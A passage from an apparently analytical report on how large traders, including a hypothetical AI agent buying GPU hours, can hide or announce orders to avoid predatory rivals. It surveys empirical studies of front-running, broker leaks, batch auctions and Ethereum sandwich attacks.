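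A trader that has done nothing wrong can still have good reason to hide its positions from an overseer, if the overseer is also a possible rival. For example, a trader who is short of cash may be unable to borrow, because it would have to show its positions to a lender who could trade against them. Brunnermeier and Pedersen give the example of Granite Partners, a fund that collapsed in 1994. Its brokers gave it less than 24 hours to produce more cash, and two of them then allegedly sold its assets below market prices in an auction open only to selected brokers.

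Brunnermeier and Pedersen also consider a **batch auction**, which collects orders over an interval and executes them together at one price. They compare it to the trading halts that exchanges already use. Long-term investors take part in the auction, and rivals can't sell early at a high price and buy back at a lower one. In the two-trader example, the rival stays out of the auction and the price falls only to 108 before recovering to 110.

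The seller still gets 108 per unit, or 864 in all, the same as under predation. The 32 that the rival would have gained goes instead to the long-term investors, who buy all 8 units at the lowest price. In this example, a batch auction mainly protects bystanders whose lenders are watching the price.

### Announcing the trade

**Sunshine trading** means announcing a trade in advance to show that it is not based on private information. Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, found that it typically lowers the announcer's costs, because other traders learn which orders carry no information and those who might take the other side have time to prepare.

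Kyle's model can show the first of these effects on its own. In the GPU version, noise traders lose $200 a round on average. Suppose a university accounts for half the variance of the noise orders and announces its order beforehand, and everyone believes it has no private information. The market makers can subtract the university's order from the total, so it no longer moves the price, and the university's average cost falls from $100 to zero. But the informed trader has less noise to hide in, so the price impact of every remaining order rises by 41%, and the other noise traders lose an average of $141 instead of $100. Admati and Pfleiderer found the effect on other traders ambiguous, presumably because better preparation can offset some of this increase.

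A trader who announces a trade has difficulty convincing others that the trade is uninformed. *Order anticipation around predictable trades* points out that Admati and Pfleiderer assume market makers know this for certain. But a trader with private information benefits from appearing uninformed, so it has a strong reason to make the same announcement. Without proof, others may have to judge from how prices respond to the first few trades.

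Evidence on announced trades has been scarce because few traders announce their trades. Barone and Lillo (2026), in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade*, studied them on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange that records all its activity publicly. Traders there can have the exchange split a large order into equal pieces and place one every 30 seconds. Anyone can see the direction, size and duration of such an order as soon as it starts. Barone and Lillo compared 465,000 of these orders with 4.3 million large orders that traders split up themselves without announcing them.

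At typical volatility, the visible orders moved the price about 9 basis points (hundredths of a percent) less than comparable hidden ones. While the visible orders were running, other traders offered more on the opposite side, especially when the announced order was large. Hidden orders in the same direction as the visible ones had a larger lasting effect on the price, which fits the theory that traders who announce their orders shift costs onto those who don't.

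This is good evidence that openness can attract help instead of predators, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for a large forced trade. Traders chose whether to be visible, and those with private information probably chose not to be. The typical visible order was only about $9,100, too small to be worth attacking, although one in twenty exceeded roughly half a million dollars.

### Restraint among traders who meet again

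Rivals who know that a trader must trade might also choose not to exploit it, if they expect to be in the same position one day. *Episodic Liquidity Crises*, by Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, models when this is likely. In the model, trading fast costs extra. The price depends on how much the large traders hold, as before, but it also drops while they are selling and recovers from that extra drop when they stop.

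With one seller and one rival, the speeds at which they trade at time t are

seller: a·exp(−gt/3k) + b·exp(gt/k)

rival: a·exp(−gt/3k) − b·exp(gt/k)

where g measures the permanent price impact, k the temporary one, and a and b depend on the size of the sale. The term in a is the same for both and shrinks over time, so they begin by racing each other to sell. The term in b grows, and near the end it makes the rival buy back while the seller hurries to finish.

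The race leaves the two traders worse off in total, because the rival gains between half and four-fifths of what the seller loses, depending on g and k. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example, the rival gained everything the seller lost, so cooperating would not have raised their combined profit. In this model, two traders who take turns being in trouble would both be better off if neither preyed on the other.

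Whether rivals hold back depends on how much they value future dealings. Suppose preying on a forced seller gains the rival 1 and costs the seller 2, and each trader has an independent 10% chance of having to sell in any period. If both show restraint, a trader saves 2 whenever it has to sell (a 10% chance) and gives up 1 whenever only the other does (a 9% chance). On average, restraint is worth 0.11 a period. Preying today brings in 1 but ends the arrangement for good, so restraint pays only if a dollar next period is worth at least 90 cents to the trader today. If the chance of having to sell is 1%, the dollar must be worth at least 99 cents.

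The traders' needs must also be similar. If trouble is rare, and one trader gets into it less than half as often as the other, that trader will not cooperate, however patient it is. It would give up more opportunities than it could expect to get back.

Restraint is most likely to fail when a trader has a large position to sell, because doubling the size of a forced sale quadruples the gain from preying on it, while the value of future cooperation stays the same. When the size of sales varies, Carlin and colleagues find that traders can do best by leaving each other alone up to some threshold and not retaliating for predation above it. If sizes follow a normal distribution and cooperation is only just sustainable, the threshold is about 1.4 standard deviations, and roughly 17% of forced sales would exceed it. Restraint is easier to sustain among traders who meet in several markets, but when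 it breaks down, it does so in all of them.

The model describes a cartel that protects only its members, who can prey on outsiders or charge them for their services. A buying agent that appears once for a single client is an outsider, and so is one whose operator can replace its account with a new one, since nobody can later punish it for preying on others or repay it for refraining. Members sometimes break the agreement too. Carlin and colleagues quote a 2004 newspaper report that Citigroup had sold 11 billion euros of government bonds within minutes and bought some back more cheaply in less than an hour. Other bond houses complained that it had violated an unspoken agreement.

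### Hiding a need from a rival who watches prices

In the models of predation so far, rivals know exactly who has to trade. *Strategic Execution in the Presence of an Uninformed Arbitrageur* (Moallemi, Park and Van Roy, 2008) considers a rival who doesn't know how much a trader has to sell and can only guess from price movements. Each period, the price moves in proportion to their combined trades, plus a random amount. The rival has one more period than the trader to close its own position.

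Suppose the GPU agent has 20 working days, pays the price that results from each of its orders, and still moves the price by 2 cents per 10,000 hours. With no rival, it should buy 10,000 hours a day, which costs $42,000 in price impact but is easy to spot. If it instead buys everything over the last two days, the cost rises to $60,000, but no rival can profit from what it learns. A rival that sees the first purchase can act on it only on the last day, when it gets the same price as the agent. It can profit from the agent's last purchase only if it bought before seeing the agent trade.

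The best choice between these extremes depends on what Moallemi and colleagues call relative volume, which is the rival's uncertainty about the size of the agent's need divided by the typical amount of noise trading in one period. When relative volume is low, the agent's purchases are hard to pick out from everyone else's, so it can spread them evenly and ignore the rival. When it is high, the agent should wait until close to the deadline. If a rival's guess about the agent's need is typically off by 100,000 hours and daily noise trading is around 10,000, relative volume is 10, and the best strategy reveals almost nothing until the end.

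Moallemi and colleagues found that spreading trades evenly when relative volume is high can cost up to twice as much as the best strategy. At intermediate relative volumes, the best strategy beats any schedule of equal trades by close to 20%, even one that starts at the ideal time. Its advantage comes from reacting to prices. The trader slows down when random price movements have misled the rival, so that the mistake lasts, and speeds up when the rival's estimate is getting more accurate, to finish before the rival can use it.

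Unlike the insider's strategy under public disclosure, this kind of hiding requires no randomness. A fixed rule sets each trade based on the trader's need, the rival's position and the rival's likely beliefs, which the trader can work out from past prices. An owner who knew the rule and the need could therefore check every purchase. With only the purchases to go on, the owner would see almost no activity for 18 days and could not tell whether the agent was waiting or malfunctioning.

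Waiting would be risky in the real GPU market. In the basic model, the agent can always buy any amount if it pays enough, but a few small sellers might not have 200,000 hours to offer in two days.

### When to announce and when to hide

Announcing a trade helps most when sellers would otherwise charge the trader more because they suspect it knows something they don't. It helps least when sellers already believe the trader is uninformed and the danger is that rivals will learn how badly it needs to trade. A university that buys the same number of GPU hours every September can announce safely because neither the date nor the amount depends on news. Nobody has reason to believe an agent that appears without warning and claims to have no private information.

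The trader also needs to know whether its rivals would buy or sell. *Liquidation in the Face of Adversity* (Schöneborn and Schied, 2009) models rivals who know of a forced sale and can keep trading after the seller has to stop. Whether they prey on the seller or take the other side depends on market liquidity, the number of rivals and how long they can wait. According to *Optimal Execution in a Multiplayer Model of Transient Price Impact* (2016), Schöneborn and Schied also found that the seller can sometimes do better with a shorter trading period, so it may benefit from publicly committing to finish early. *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* (Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues, 2015) concludes from theory and an oil fund's predictable trades that rivals tend to take the other side in markets where prices recover quickly after a large trade.

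A large buyer has less to fear from rivals who must end each day with no holdings than from rivals who can keep what they buy. *The Effects of High-Frequency Anticipatory Trading* (Xu and Cheng, 2023) adds to Kyle's model a fast trader who gets a rough signal of a large order before it executes. If the fast trader is happy to hold what it buys, it buys ahead of the large order and again alongside it, which always hurts the large trader. If holding the asset is costly enough, it buys ahead and then sells to the large trader. This can leave the large trader better off than with no fast trader, if there is plenty of noise trading when the fast trader first buys or if the fast trader's signal is poor.

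These conditions mostly favour hiding for the GPU agent, which faces a few well-informed rivals in a thin market and has no long-term relationships to protect it. It would do better to announce if it found many sellers with idle capacity and could show them the client's instructions as proof that it was not acting on private news. Even then, it should announce only the amount, not its price ceiling, which the supplier agent exploited in the earlier bargaining experiment.

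Predation is worst when only one rival knows that the agent must trade, because that rival has no competition when it buys and resells. An agent that suspects a leak to one rival may therefore do better to tell the whole market, even if it would have preferred to tell no one.

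## Trading records: do rivals detect and exploit large orders?

Rivals can respond to a large purchase by selling to the buyer, as dealers do, by exploiting the buyer's need to buy, or by back-running. Each response should leave a different pattern in trading records. The price should stay up only after back-running, because in that case the higher price reflects real news about value.

| What rivals are doing | Early in the purchase | Later | Price afterwards |
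|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dealing | Selling | Buying back | Falls back |
| Preying on a need | Buying | Selling | Falls back |
| Back-running | Learning | Buying | Stays up |

### Rivals who changed sides

In *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (2017), van Kervel and Menkveld tested these predictions on Swedish shares. At the end of each day, the main Swedish exchange published which member firms had traded with each other, so van Kervel and Menkveld could identify ten large high-frequency trading firms. These firms use programs that place and cancel orders in fractions of a second, and they usually end the day holding few shares. Two mutual funds, a pension fund and a sovereign wealth fund supplied records of their trades in 30 stocks from January 2011 to March 2013, from which van Kervel and Menkveld reconstructed 5,136 large orders. The average order was worth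 $2.2 million and took 156 trades and a little over four hours to fill.

When an institution was buying, the fast traders at first sold, by about $20,000 of the stock on average over the first seven hours, which is most of a trading day. If the institution was still buying after that, they started buying too, and after about 20 trading hours they had bought roughly $300,000 more than they had sold. They did much the same in reverse when institutions were selling. Only about a sixth of the institutions' purchases and a tenth of their sales lasted long enough for the switch to show clearly. The agent buying GPU hours over 20 working days would give its rivals far more time to make such a switch.

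The institutions and the fast traders might both have been reacting to the same market conditions. To check, van Kervel and Menkveld matched each order with a period when the same stock had similar volume, returns, volatility and balance of buying and selling, but none of the four institutions was trading. Fast traders also went against price movements in those periods. In the periods matched to purchases, they did not later switch sides, but the comparison for sales was less clear. So the early selling looks partly like ordinary dealing, while the late buying seems to be a response to the institution's order.

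The late buying also fits back-running better than predation. Van Kervel and Menkveld sorted the orders by how far the price had moved a day after each one ended, and fast traders clearly joined in only with the top third. But none of the four institutions was the kind of heavily indebted fund that has to sell in a hurry, so predation would have been hard to find in this sample.

Orders cost the institutions more when fast traders traded more in the same direction. A one-standard-deviation increase in this trading was associated with about $4,500 in extra costs, roughly the average cost of a whole order, but only about $850 in extra revenue for the fast traders. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example of predation, the rival gained everything the seller lost. Here, other traders may have spotted the same orders and taken a share of the gains. Fast traders may also have caused only part of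 the extra cost, because an order that moves the price a long way is easier to notice.

When fast traders traded heavily in the same direction as an institution's order, the institution traded about 6,500 shares every five minutes before they changed sides and about 3,000 afterwards. Institutions normally built up their positions at a steady pace, so they may have noticed the fast traders and slowed down. Their share of the market's volume also varied more between five-minute intervals before the switch than after it. They could have been randomising their orders, or simply buying more whenever the price looked good.

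### Dealers in a hurry

Korajczyk and Murphy (2018), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, had a much larger set of records from Canada. The regulator gave them every order, change and cancellation from January 2012 to June 2013, about 60 billion messages, but with codes in place of traders' names, so they had to infer each trader's type from its activity. Their main test for a fast trader was whether it typically cancelled its orders within a quarter of a second, about as quickly as a person can react. They found 68 fast traders that acted as dealers. They also linked trades in the same direction under the same code and counted any series worth at least 100,000 Canadian dollars as a large trade, which gave them nearly 1.2 million large trades.

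A dealer that sells to an institution usually wants to buy the shares back soon, in case the price rises. The fast dealers reversed 21.6% of their position over the next 15 minutes when no large trade was under way, and 32.4% during a large trade. A dealer that had sold 10,000 shares it did not own would buy back 3,240 of them instead of 2,160, competing with the institution that was still buying.

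Korajczyk and Murphy attribute the difference, a third of the total, to information the dealers inferred from the institution's trade, and the rest to routine management of the dealers' own risk. This assumes that a dealer who had inferred nothing would have kept reversing its position at the usual speed. But such a dealer might also hurry to buy back simply because the price was climbing.

There is stronger evidence that fast trading makes some large orders more expensive. The cost of trading large amounts fell after a new fee on order messages made it harder for fast traders to keep adjusting their orders. The drop was largest for institutions whose past trades had been profitable.

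The two studies measured different things, which may explain why the Canadian dealers seem to have started competing with institutions much sooner than the Swedish ones. If a dealer is buying back quickly but has still sold more than it has bought, Van Kervel and Menkveld would record it as taking the other side, while Korajczyk and Murphy would record it as competing.

### What gives an order away

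Rivals can spot a large order from public data. Korajczyk and Murphy could predict large trades from recent price changes, the balance between purchases and sales, and the balance between buy and sell orders still waiting. The fast dealers' positions moved with the part of institutional trading that these data predicted.

Other investors' orders are also predictable over much shorter periods. *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* (Hirschey, 2021) found that when fast traders on the American exchange Nasdaq bought immediately at the asking price, other investors tended to do the same shortly afterwards. Van Kervel and Menkveld, describing an earlier version of the paper, report that the pattern held over the next 30 seconds. It was stronger when other investors found it harder to disguise their orders, as one would expect if fast traders were anticipating those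 orders. But the data do not identify institutions, so they cannot show whether the fast traders had detected one large order or predicted the behaviour of many small investors.

A British regulator's study, *Are high-frequency traders anticipating the order flow?*, was less successful at separating anticipation from speed. According to the regulator's summary, reproduced by Markets Media, the study found no sign that fast traders systematically anticipated orders that other traders sent to several exchanges almost simultaneously. Over seconds or tens of seconds, the regulator could not tell whether fast traders were anticipating orders or simply reacting to news before everyone else, because the patterns fitted both explanations.

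In *Order anticipation around predictable trades*, Mehmet Sağlam built three signals from how traders split large orders into small ones. According to Yang and Zhu, he found that large orders cost more when the pieces were similar in size, came at even intervals or went through at a constant rate.

Regular orders might cost more for another reason, such as less skilled traders placing them. Sağlam therefore used two changes that made orders harder to anticipate: an American ban on sending orders to an exchange through a broker's connection without the broker's checks, and an increase in noise trading. Being predictable cost traders less when anticipation was harder, which is difficult to explain by skill alone.

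The announced orders on Hyperliquid were even more regular but moved the price less than hidden ones, so regularity does not always cost a trader money. It seems to do so when it reveals an unannounced order from a trader who may have private information.

### Brokers who pass it on

A trader who hides an order from the market still has to show it to whoever carries it out. In *The Relevance of Broker Networks for Information Diffusion in the Stock Market*, Di Maggio, Franzoni and colleagues (2017) examined American institutions' trades from 1999 to 2014 and the brokers that handled them. When a hedge fund placed a large and ultimately profitable order, other investors became more likely to trade in the same direction through the same broker while the broker was still filling it. Di Maggio and colleagues found that these followers earned about twice their normal trading returns.

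Investors with similar styles often buy the same stocks, so Di Maggio and colleagues tried to rule out coincidence. The pattern persisted among followers who had not previously traded the stock, and when the researchers left out days with earnings announcements or new analyst recommendations. It disappeared when they moved the date of the large order back four weeks. It was also absent when the fund and the broker belonged to the same institution. If brokers had only been looking for someone to take the other side, they should have done that for their own colleagues too.

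Activist investors, who buy a stake in a company to change how it is run, provided another test. At the time, they had ten days after reaching 5% to report the stake to the American regulator. Until they reported it, few people apart from the activist's broker knew about the purchases. In a summary of the research, Di Maggio (2019) reports that the broker's best clients were more likely than usual to buy the target's shares just before the activist reported its stake, while its less lucrative clients tended to sell.

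Funds may tolerate leaks by their brokers because they get tips in return. Those that had placed informed orders in the past were more likely to follow other funds' orders later, and Di Maggio calculates that the tips were worth more than the competition cost. He compares the arrangement to a club whose rules the brokers enforce. It resembles the restraint in Carlin and colleagues' model, except that members share information instead of agreeing not to exploit it. The bargain may come at the expense of investors outside the club.

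Yang and Zhu mention a follow-up by Barbon and others, which found that brokers also leaked news of fire sales. Favoured clients therefore learned that someone needed to sell, which is the information a predatory trader wants.

### Two traders with known needs

In 1998, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily, ran short of cash to back its positions. In *Was There Front Running During the LTCM Crisis?*, Cai (2003) studied trading records for Treasury bond futures, which are contracts to buy or sell US government bonds at a later date. The records used codes instead of names, but customers of one firm, "PI7", placed orders that closely matched what Cai knew of LTCM's trading. During the crisis, market makers as a group traded in the same direction as those customers, one or two minutes before them.

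Before LTCM's rescue, market makers who traded ahead more intensively made larger abnormal profits, as did those who dealt more with PI7's customers. After a group of private firms put new money into the fund, LTCM no longer had to trade so quickly, and the same market makers tended to do worse. As a group, they lost more after the rescue than they had gained before it. This is what one would expect if they had been betting on LTCM's need to trade quickly.

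Bessembinder and colleagues studied a trader whose needs were even better known. The United States Oil Fund held oil futures, and every month it had to sell those about to expire and buy later ones, on dates it published on its website. In early 2009 it managed more than $4.2 billion. Its monthly sale was often larger than the normal trading volume in the two minutes used to set the day's official price. One trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was very easy to profit from the fund.

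Bessembinder and colleagues, however, found little or no predatory trading in the records of individual accounts for the year from March 2008. On the days the fund traded, more accounts offered to take the other side, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Some traders did sell the expiring contract before the fund did, but they bought it back on the day of the fund's sale as well as afterwards, and so absorbed part of what the fund was selling.

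The fund still paid about 0.25% each month, or 3% a year, because prices moved against it before it traded. Bessembinder and colleagues attribute this to the size of its orders. Their model implies that the fund would have paid more without the traders who sold early, but the records contain no month without those traders to compare.

#### Why the oil fund fared better

Rivals apparently knew about both traders' needs, so that knowledge alone does not explain the difference. In Bessembinder and colleagues' model, the outcome depends partly on how quickly prices recover from a trade compared with how far ahead rivals act. They estimated that the temporary effect of an order on oil futures prices almost disappeared within one to three minutes. Most of the direct effect of a rival's sale the day before should therefore have worn off before the fund sold. LTCM's rivals acted only a minute or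 two ahead, so even if Treasury bond futures recovered as quickly as oil futures did a decade later, LTCM would often have traded before the price had recovered.

The oil fund also told everyone about its trades in advance, so many traders could compete for its business. By contrast, the market makers who handled LTCM's orders were the traders best placed to exploit it. In the model, a seller does better when traders who know about the sale compete with each other than when none of them take part, unless all price effects are permanent.

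That exception matters for the Swedish orders, which seem to have carried information. The more a rival learns about such an order, the less it wants to take the other side, whereas the oil fund's orders were safe to trade against. Whether an order carries information probably distinguishes the cases better than whether rivals can see it.

The two examples cover one fund in one crisis and another fund in a single year, so they are weak support for a general rule. Xu and Cheng cite three other studies in which predictable orders attracted people willing to take the other side and had less effect on the price.

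### What trading records cannot show

The trading records in these studies don't show why a trader bought or sold. Suppose an account sells oil futures on Monday and the oil fund sells on Tuesday. If the account buys back on Tuesday, it has taken the other side of the fund's sale. If it waits until the fund has finished selling and the price has dropped further, it looks like a predator. The Monday trade is the same in both cases. Even the full sequence may be ambiguous, because a trader who meant to prey on the fund might get nervous and buy back early.

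Records also rarely show how a rival found out about an order. A market maker who received a tip could have placed the same orders as one who guessed well. The first version of Cai's *Trader Exploitation of Order Flow Information During the LTCM Crisis* (2009) called the trading "front running", which usually means using knowledge of a customer's order in breach of a duty. The published version calls it "anticipatory trading". Di Maggio and colleagues likewise infer leaks from who traded with whom, without seeing any messages from brokers to clients.

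Splitting an order is not proof of concealment either. Van Kervel, Kwan and Westerholm (2018) identified 30,092 large institutional orders in Finnish stocks in 2007. During an average order, other large orders in the opposite direction made up 17.3% of the market's volume. A trader who splits an order gives these opposing orders time to arrive, and their presence lowers trading costs.

The best-hidden orders are the hardest to study. Korajczyk and Murphy could link trades only if they carried the same code, and van Kervel and Menkveld point out that investors often use several brokers. A large order spread across four brokers could look like four smaller ones. The Swedish data avoid this problem because the institutions supplied their own trades. They did not supply their original instructions, however, so van Kervel and Menkveld had to infer which trades belonged together. They joined trades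 on consecutive days only if the institution had traded in the last half-hour of the first day and the first half-hour of the next. An institution that paused overnight to mislead rivals would appear to have placed two orders.

Even complete records could not show why rivals left an order alone. Most of the Swedish orders ended before the fast traders changed sides. The institutions may have hidden those orders well, or the orders may have been too short or contained too little information to be worth following. The records also leave out orders that investors never placed. Korajczyk and Murphy cite work by Weller suggesting that investors do less research when algorithmic trading is more common, so some may respond to the risk of being exploited by not gathering information in the first place.

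These records also identify traders by name, speed or broker, and do not show whether a program followed fixed rules or had learned its strategy from data, which is a more basic gap for anyone studying AI agents. Most of the records are more than ten years old. The Swedish study would now be hard to repeat because the exchange let its members choose in March 2014 whether to reveal their trades, and many of the fast traders stayed hidden.

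## Rule changes: what happens when a market alters who can see an order

Rivals could exploit large orders only because market rules let them learn about those orders and act in time. A market can therefore protect traders by hiding orders, so that rivals know less, or by changing how trades take place, so that rivals gain less from what they know. If the market hides orders, an agent still has to guard its plan, which somebody, usually the operator, can read. If the market changes how trades take place so that an agent would lose nothing when rivals read its order, the agent has no reason to hide it.

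### Hidden orders, dark pools and late reports

Most exchanges publish an order book, which lists the orders waiting to trade, and match new orders against it continuously. Many let traders place "iceberg" orders, which display only part of their size. The agent buying GPU hours could bid for 10,000 hours but display only 1,000. Each time it bought the displayed 1,000, another 1,000 would appear. The drawback is that each new slice normally queues behind other bids at the same price.

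The slices can also reveal the order, since a rival that sees 1,000 hours reappear several times can guess that more are coming. Mahfouz, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Opponent Modeling in Auction Markets*, suggest that traders could learn to recognise such patterns. In a simulated share market, they trained a small neural network to identify which of four types of trader had placed an order, using only that order and the state of the market when it arrived. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They did not test it on iceberg orders, and their simulated traders did not try to disguise themselves.

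A dark pool hides the whole order book and publishes only completed trades. It suits uninformed traders best, because informed traders tend to want the same side of the market at the same time, and many of them would find nobody in the pool to trade with. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) cites a model by Zhu in which dark pools attract relatively more uninformed traders, which makes prices on open exchanges more informative.

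In the model that Aldridge (2026) develops in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traders who can see the queue waste time by waiting for a better moment or rushing to get ahead of others. Hiding the queue stops this. In the paper's simulation, total welfare was 17% higher in a dark pool than on an open exchange. This result holds only if orders arrive fairly often and traders' valuations don't differ too much. The model also treats prices as transfers, so a trader's loss to a predator doesn't reduce total welfare if the predator gains the same amount. The model therefore shows that dark pools can save time, but not that they protect traders from exploitation.

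Late reporting protects traders in a different way. A fund can sell a large block to one dealer, who resells it gradually. If the sale is reported immediately, other traders know that the dealer needs to sell. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example, a rival's knowledge of the sale cost the seller 32. A dealer who can resell before the report comes out can therefore afford to pay the fund up to that much more. Those who buy from the dealer in the meantime bear the cost, because the prices they pay do not yet reflect the rest of the block.

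A delay in disclosure doesn't stop people who already know from trading. In Di Maggio's research, brokers' clients bought ahead of activist investors' reports during this kind of delay. Because the public didn't yet know, the brokers had valuable information to share.

### Charging for messages and trading in batches

Canada left orders visible but made reacting to them more expensive. In 2012 its regulator began charging for the messages that place, change and cancel orders. The charge fell mainly on fast dealers, who send far more of these messages per trade than anyone else. Korajczyk and Murphy found that large orders then became cheaper, which is good evidence that a rule can weaken exploitation without hiding anything. But dealers also change their prices to protect themselves from news. If each change costs money, they have reason to leave a wider gap between their buying and selling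 prices, which would hurt small investors who have little to hide.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a bigger change in 2015. On a continuous exchange, when public news changes what a share is worth, dealers rush to withdraw their old prices while other fast traders rush to trade at them. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, explain why the dealer usually loses. If N equally fast firms react, one is the dealer and the other N − 1 are trying to beat it, so the dealer loses with probability (N − 1)/N, or nine times in ten with ten firms. Dealers cover these losses by charging all their customers more.

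Budish, Cramton and Shim's remedy is to hold batch auctions with sealed orders at very short intervals. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) gives a tenth of a second as an example. Arriving a microsecond earlier no longer helps, and the dealer has time to withdraw an old price before anyone can trade at it. Traders who still want to buy have to compete by offering a higher price.

#### Taiwan drops its auctions

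The clearest test comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which held a batch auction about every five seconds until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Indriawan and colleagues compared its 100 largest stocks with similar Korean ones, excluding February to April 2020 from their main analysis because of the pandemic. The part of trading costs that covers dealers' losses to faster or better-informed traders rose by 36%, while the part that covers dealers' other costs and profits fell by 11%. Overall, trading immediately became about 5% more expensive. In the less heavily traded of the Taiwanese stocks, the two changes cancelled out.

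Others have judged the switch more favourably. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and found higher volume and a smaller gap between buying and selling prices under continuous trading. Citadel Securities is a market maker with an interest in continuous trading. A study by Lee and others, as described by Aldridge, found that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more efficient, but that individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. The studies used different stocks and comparison markets, which may explain part of the disagreement. The switch probably made dealers easier to exploit in the largest stocks, though the net cost to investors was small.

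Indriawan and colleagues also found that trading volume rose. Exchanges earn fees on volume, so they have little reason to adopt batch auctions even where investors would benefit.

Batch auctions have drawbacks too. News that arrives just after one auction cannot affect trading prices until the next. In the model in *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction under order cancellation* (Ge and Yang, 2025), batch auctions improve liquidity but worsen volatility. They also came last in Aldridge's welfare ranking, partly because everyone waits half an interval on average. With auctions a tenth of a second apart, that wait is a twentieth of a second, so its effect on welfare should be tiny.

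#### Europe adopts them, mostly to hide

Batch auctions have grown in Europe. The investor group Better Finance (2026), citing figures from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reports that continuous open trading on regulated markets fell from about 35% of turnover in 2022 to 27% in 2025. ESMA (2026) says frequent batch auctions were one of the main replacements. In April 2026, the trading firm Virtu (2026) put periodic auctions at 13% of trading in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, slightly ahead of dark trading at 11%.

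Many of these auctions seem to be a new way to hide orders rather than a way to end competition on speed. Aldridge notes that they grew after the EU capped dark trading. When ESMA examined them in 2019, 99.9% of the orders took their price from another market, and about 80% traded at the midpoint between that market's buying and selling prices. An auction that takes its price from a continuous market still depends on dealers there competing on speed.

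#### An order that outlasts the auction

Even an auction that sets its own price gives little protection to an order that takes days to fill. Suppose the GPU market held one auction each morning. A rival could no longer jump ahead of the agent within a morning, but it could study Monday's result and buy on Tuesday. The agent in the opening example would still lose $15,000 if the rival bought between two of the agent's purchases.

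The agent could instead buy all 200,000 hours in one auction, leaving no later purchases for the rival to exploit. But if supply stayed the same, it would pay $2.40 for every hour instead of an average of $2.20. Price impact would then cost it $80,000, compared with a total of $55,000 for spreading the order out, including the loss to the rival. The single auction would be cheaper only if it attracted enough extra sellers to increase the hours offered at each price by more than about 45%.

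### A sandwich attack, step by step

On a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, rivals may be able to read an order before it trades. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a transaction traditionally waits in a public queue until a firm called a block builder includes it in the next batch, or block. Bots watch the queue and can see what a buyer plans to purchase. They can also see the buyer's limit, because the buyer has to state the smallest amount it will accept for its money.

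In a sandwich attack, a bot buys just before a visible purchase and sells just after it. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives the amounts for an attack on 10 May 2025, when a trader spent 0.83 ETH, Ethereum's currency, on a token called RATO. The trader used Uniswap, where people trade with a pool of two currencies instead of a dealer. The pool takes a 0.3% fee from what the trader pays in, then sets the price so that the product of the two currency amounts stays constant. The pool's contents at each step can be calculated from the three trades.

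| Step | ETH in pool | RATO in pool (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.98 | 8,192 |
| Bot buys 319.5 million RATO for 1.587 ETH | 40.57 | 7,872 |
| Trader buys 157.4 million RATO for 0.830 ETH | 41.40 | 7,715 |
| Bot sells 319.5 million RATO for 1.642 ETH | 39.76 | 8,034 |

The bot's purchase leaves the pool with less RATO and more ETH, so the trader pays a higher price. The trader's purchase then raises the price again, and the bot sells into the rise. Without the bot, the trader's 0.83 ETH, or 0.8275 after the fee, would have bought

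8,192 × 0.8275 / (38.98 + 0.8275) ≈ 170.3 million RATO

The attack therefore cost the trader 12.9 million RATO, or 7.6% of what it should have received. *The Marginal Effects* puts the loss at almost 10 million, apparently because it assumes the trader would have paid the same average price as the bot.

The bot made 0.0547 ETH on its two trades but paid 0.0527 ETH of that, or 96%, as a fee on the second trade. Most of the fee went to the block builder. Bots compete for the position next to a victim, and the builder decides who gets it, so their competition mainly passes the victim's money on to the builder. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, competition between predators instead helped the victim, because the predators bought back sooner.

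### Private channels and how they leak

A trader can avoid the public queue by sending its transaction to builders through a private channel. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues found in *No Place to Hide* (2026) that the public queue's share of Ethereum swaps (exchanges of one token for another) fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% in mid-2026.

Being attacked may encourage traders to switch to private channels. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, found that about 40% of victims who kept trading moved to a private channel within 60 days of their first attack, and 54% did so by their seventh attack. But private transactions also rose from 32% to 50% of all Ethereum transactions during the four months they studied. They had no comparison group of traders who had not been attacked, so they could not tell how many victims would have switched anyway.

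Private channels seem to have protected most people who used them on Ethereum. In three years of data, Heimbach and colleagues found 1.79 million attacks on public transactions and 30,607 attacks by bots that specialised in private transactions, which earned about $620,000 before fees. Mancino and Rezzoli had earlier counted 2,932 attacks on private transactions in two months of 2024, in which victims lost $409,000. Heimbach and colleagues found far fewer for that period, and attribute part of the difference to gaps in records of the public queue, which made some public transactions look private.

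#### Leaks on Ethereum

At least 63% of the victims of private attacks had gone through an order-flow auction. These auctions show a user's pending trade to other traders, who bid to trade immediately after it and profit from any price difference it creates between pools. Blockchain traders call this back-running, but it does not involve inferring anyone's private information. The user gets part of the auction's proceeds. The auctions reject bids to trade ahead of the user, but a bot that has read the order can attack it by another route.

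Combining two feeds can reveal more than either alone. One auction service publishes selected details of each trade with a scrambled version of its identifier. Another mixes real trades with decoys and leaves out details such as the user's limit. A bot watching both can scramble the identifiers from the second feed and look for matches in the first. A match proves the trade is real and may fill in missing details. Heimbach and colleagues cannot show that attackers did this, but 28% of the victims they traced to an auction appeared in both feeds.

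Heimbach and colleagues ruled out a profitable follow-up trade in 62% of the 31,259 cases they could test. Showing those orders to bidders exposed the users to a risk with no prospect of a rebate.

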